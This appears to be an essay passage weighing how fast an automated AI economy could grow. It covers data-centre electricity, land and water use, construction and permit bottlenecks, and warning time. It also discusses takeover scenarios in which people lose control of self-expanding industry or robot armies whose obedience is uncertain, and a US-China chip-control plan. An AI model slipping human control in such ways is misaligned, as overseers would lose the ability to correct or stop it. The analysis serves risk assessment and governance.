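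Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and expect regulation and the time needed to build factories to slow automation. If both delays are serious, AI and industry would improve together over decades, and more elections would take place during that time.

### What AI uses today

Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, still take up little of the world's land, power and water. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Steady growth between those figures gives about 555 TWh for 2026. That is just under 2% of the world's electricity use that year, which will be around 29,600 TWh going by the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates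 as markets navigate energy price shocks*. A newer IEA outlook, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030.

Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) also estimate land and water footprints in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report. They expect the land footprint to grow from 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 to more than 14,500 in 2030, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. This includes data centres, power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction (The Nation Thailand, *AI boom could strain global water and power supplies by 2030*). They expect the water footprint to grow from 4.5 trillion litres in 2025 to 9.3 trillion in 2030. This counts only water used to generate electricity, not for cooling,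 according to CJWW, a Canadian radio station.

The table gives estimates for 2026 that assume steady growth between those years. The figures for farming and industry are rounder.

| | Data centres | Farming | All industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TWh a year | 555 | roughly 800 | roughly 12,000 |
| Land, square kilometres | 8,000 | 48 million | under 1.5 million, including towns and roads |
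| Fresh water, cubic kilometres a year | 5, without cooling | 2,900 | roughly 600 |

Data centres and their power supply take up about as much land as Crete, and farms take up 6,000 times as much. At the projected growth rate, data centres would cover an area equal to the world's cropland in about 50 years, or in 11 years if they doubled every year.

The rest of an automated economy would need far more land than its computers would. If it ran on solar power and used 35 times as much energy as humanity does today, its panels would cover an area as large as all the world's cropland. If the whole world grew at the rate in Binder's American model, it would reach that level of energy use between 7 and 11 years after full automation, ignoring construction delays. The panels could go on land other than cropland, though, and the Sahara alone could hold more than half of them.

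### Owners, permits and customers

Most factory owners do not want to live on a planet covered in factories, because they and their children need food and breathable air. Governments already protect farmland, parks and rivers, at least partly, and a richer economy could afford to protect more. As long as people control the machines, they can put them in deserts and leave plenty of room for everyone. Slower construction becomes lethal only if people lose that control, or if the few who keep it stop caring about everyone else.

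Consumer demand is also limited. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, the solar panels needed to supply it would cover about half the Sahara. Growth far beyond that would require much more demand, which could come from an arms race, where each side always wants more than the other, or from machines that buy from other machines.

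For now, building is slow even when money is plentiful. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest 75% more in 2026. That is more than ten times the yearly amount in Binder's twelve-year case, although they spend it on data centres rather than on factories that copy themselves. Still, the IEA kept its central forecast for 2030 close to the previous year's because the companies couldn't get enough equipment or grid connections. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, power lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, with delays measured in years.

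Public opposition adds to the delays. The IEA says that communities are pushing back against data centres and that the number of applications is straining planning systems. Some American developers are planning their own gas power stations to avoid waiting for the grid, but only about a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building, and gas turbines are scarce too.

These delays are good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about an automated economy. Robots could make turbines and transformers, and AI might help companies get permits or win local support. Binder thinks such obstacles would delay growth by a few years at most. He also doubts that a few jobs only humans can do would hold it back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But those workers could strike, and whoever ran the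 economy would have to keep them alive as long as it couldn't run without them.

Binder's calculations don't show that rapid growth is likely, as Vasco Grilo noted when he reposted Moorhouse's interview. Grilo guesses that the risk of human extinction in the next ten years is about one in ten million. That estimate seems far too confident for something nobody knows how to measure, but one can accept every number in Binder's tables and still think the risk is low.

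Some critics reject the economics of explosive growth. "AI 2040", the follow-up to "AI 2027", describes a scenario in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Faster, Please!'s *Week In Review #41* rejects those figures as absurd, though it accepts that superintelligence may come fairly soon.

### Years of warning

The slow version would give people far more warning. If the land under automated industry doubled every year, it would take about six and a half years to grow from 1% of the total to all of it. At the pace of Bostrom's scenario, that would take less than six days. The owners would also publish most of the figures, so people could notice the growth without infrared satellites.

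But people can see a problem for decades without stopping it, as they have with climate change. Destroying one AI's factories early enough would end the danger in the fast version, but in the slow one there may be thousands of companies and dozens of governments, each with a reason to continue as long as the others do. Critch suggests both giving every AI system a strong preference against harming humanity and reducing the competition itself. Either would take agreement among rivals. One advantage of having many actors is that some will have land, weapons and courts of their own, and may use them to defend the places where people live.

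An agreement would be easier to enforce if it covered something that few people can make. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, all in the two countries or in places under their strong influence. Steel mills and robot workshops would be much harder to count, but without chips they would have no AI to run them. The plan would work best before an automated economy had built its own chip factories in many countries.

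Early mistakes would also be easier to undo. A government that had let solar panels cover too much farmland could order their removal and plant crops the next spring, provided the soil was still good. Ten years later, the AI's machines might be pumping a city's water and making its medicine, so switching them off would kill people. The army might consist of robots by then, and the government would need its own AI to predict whether the robots would obey.
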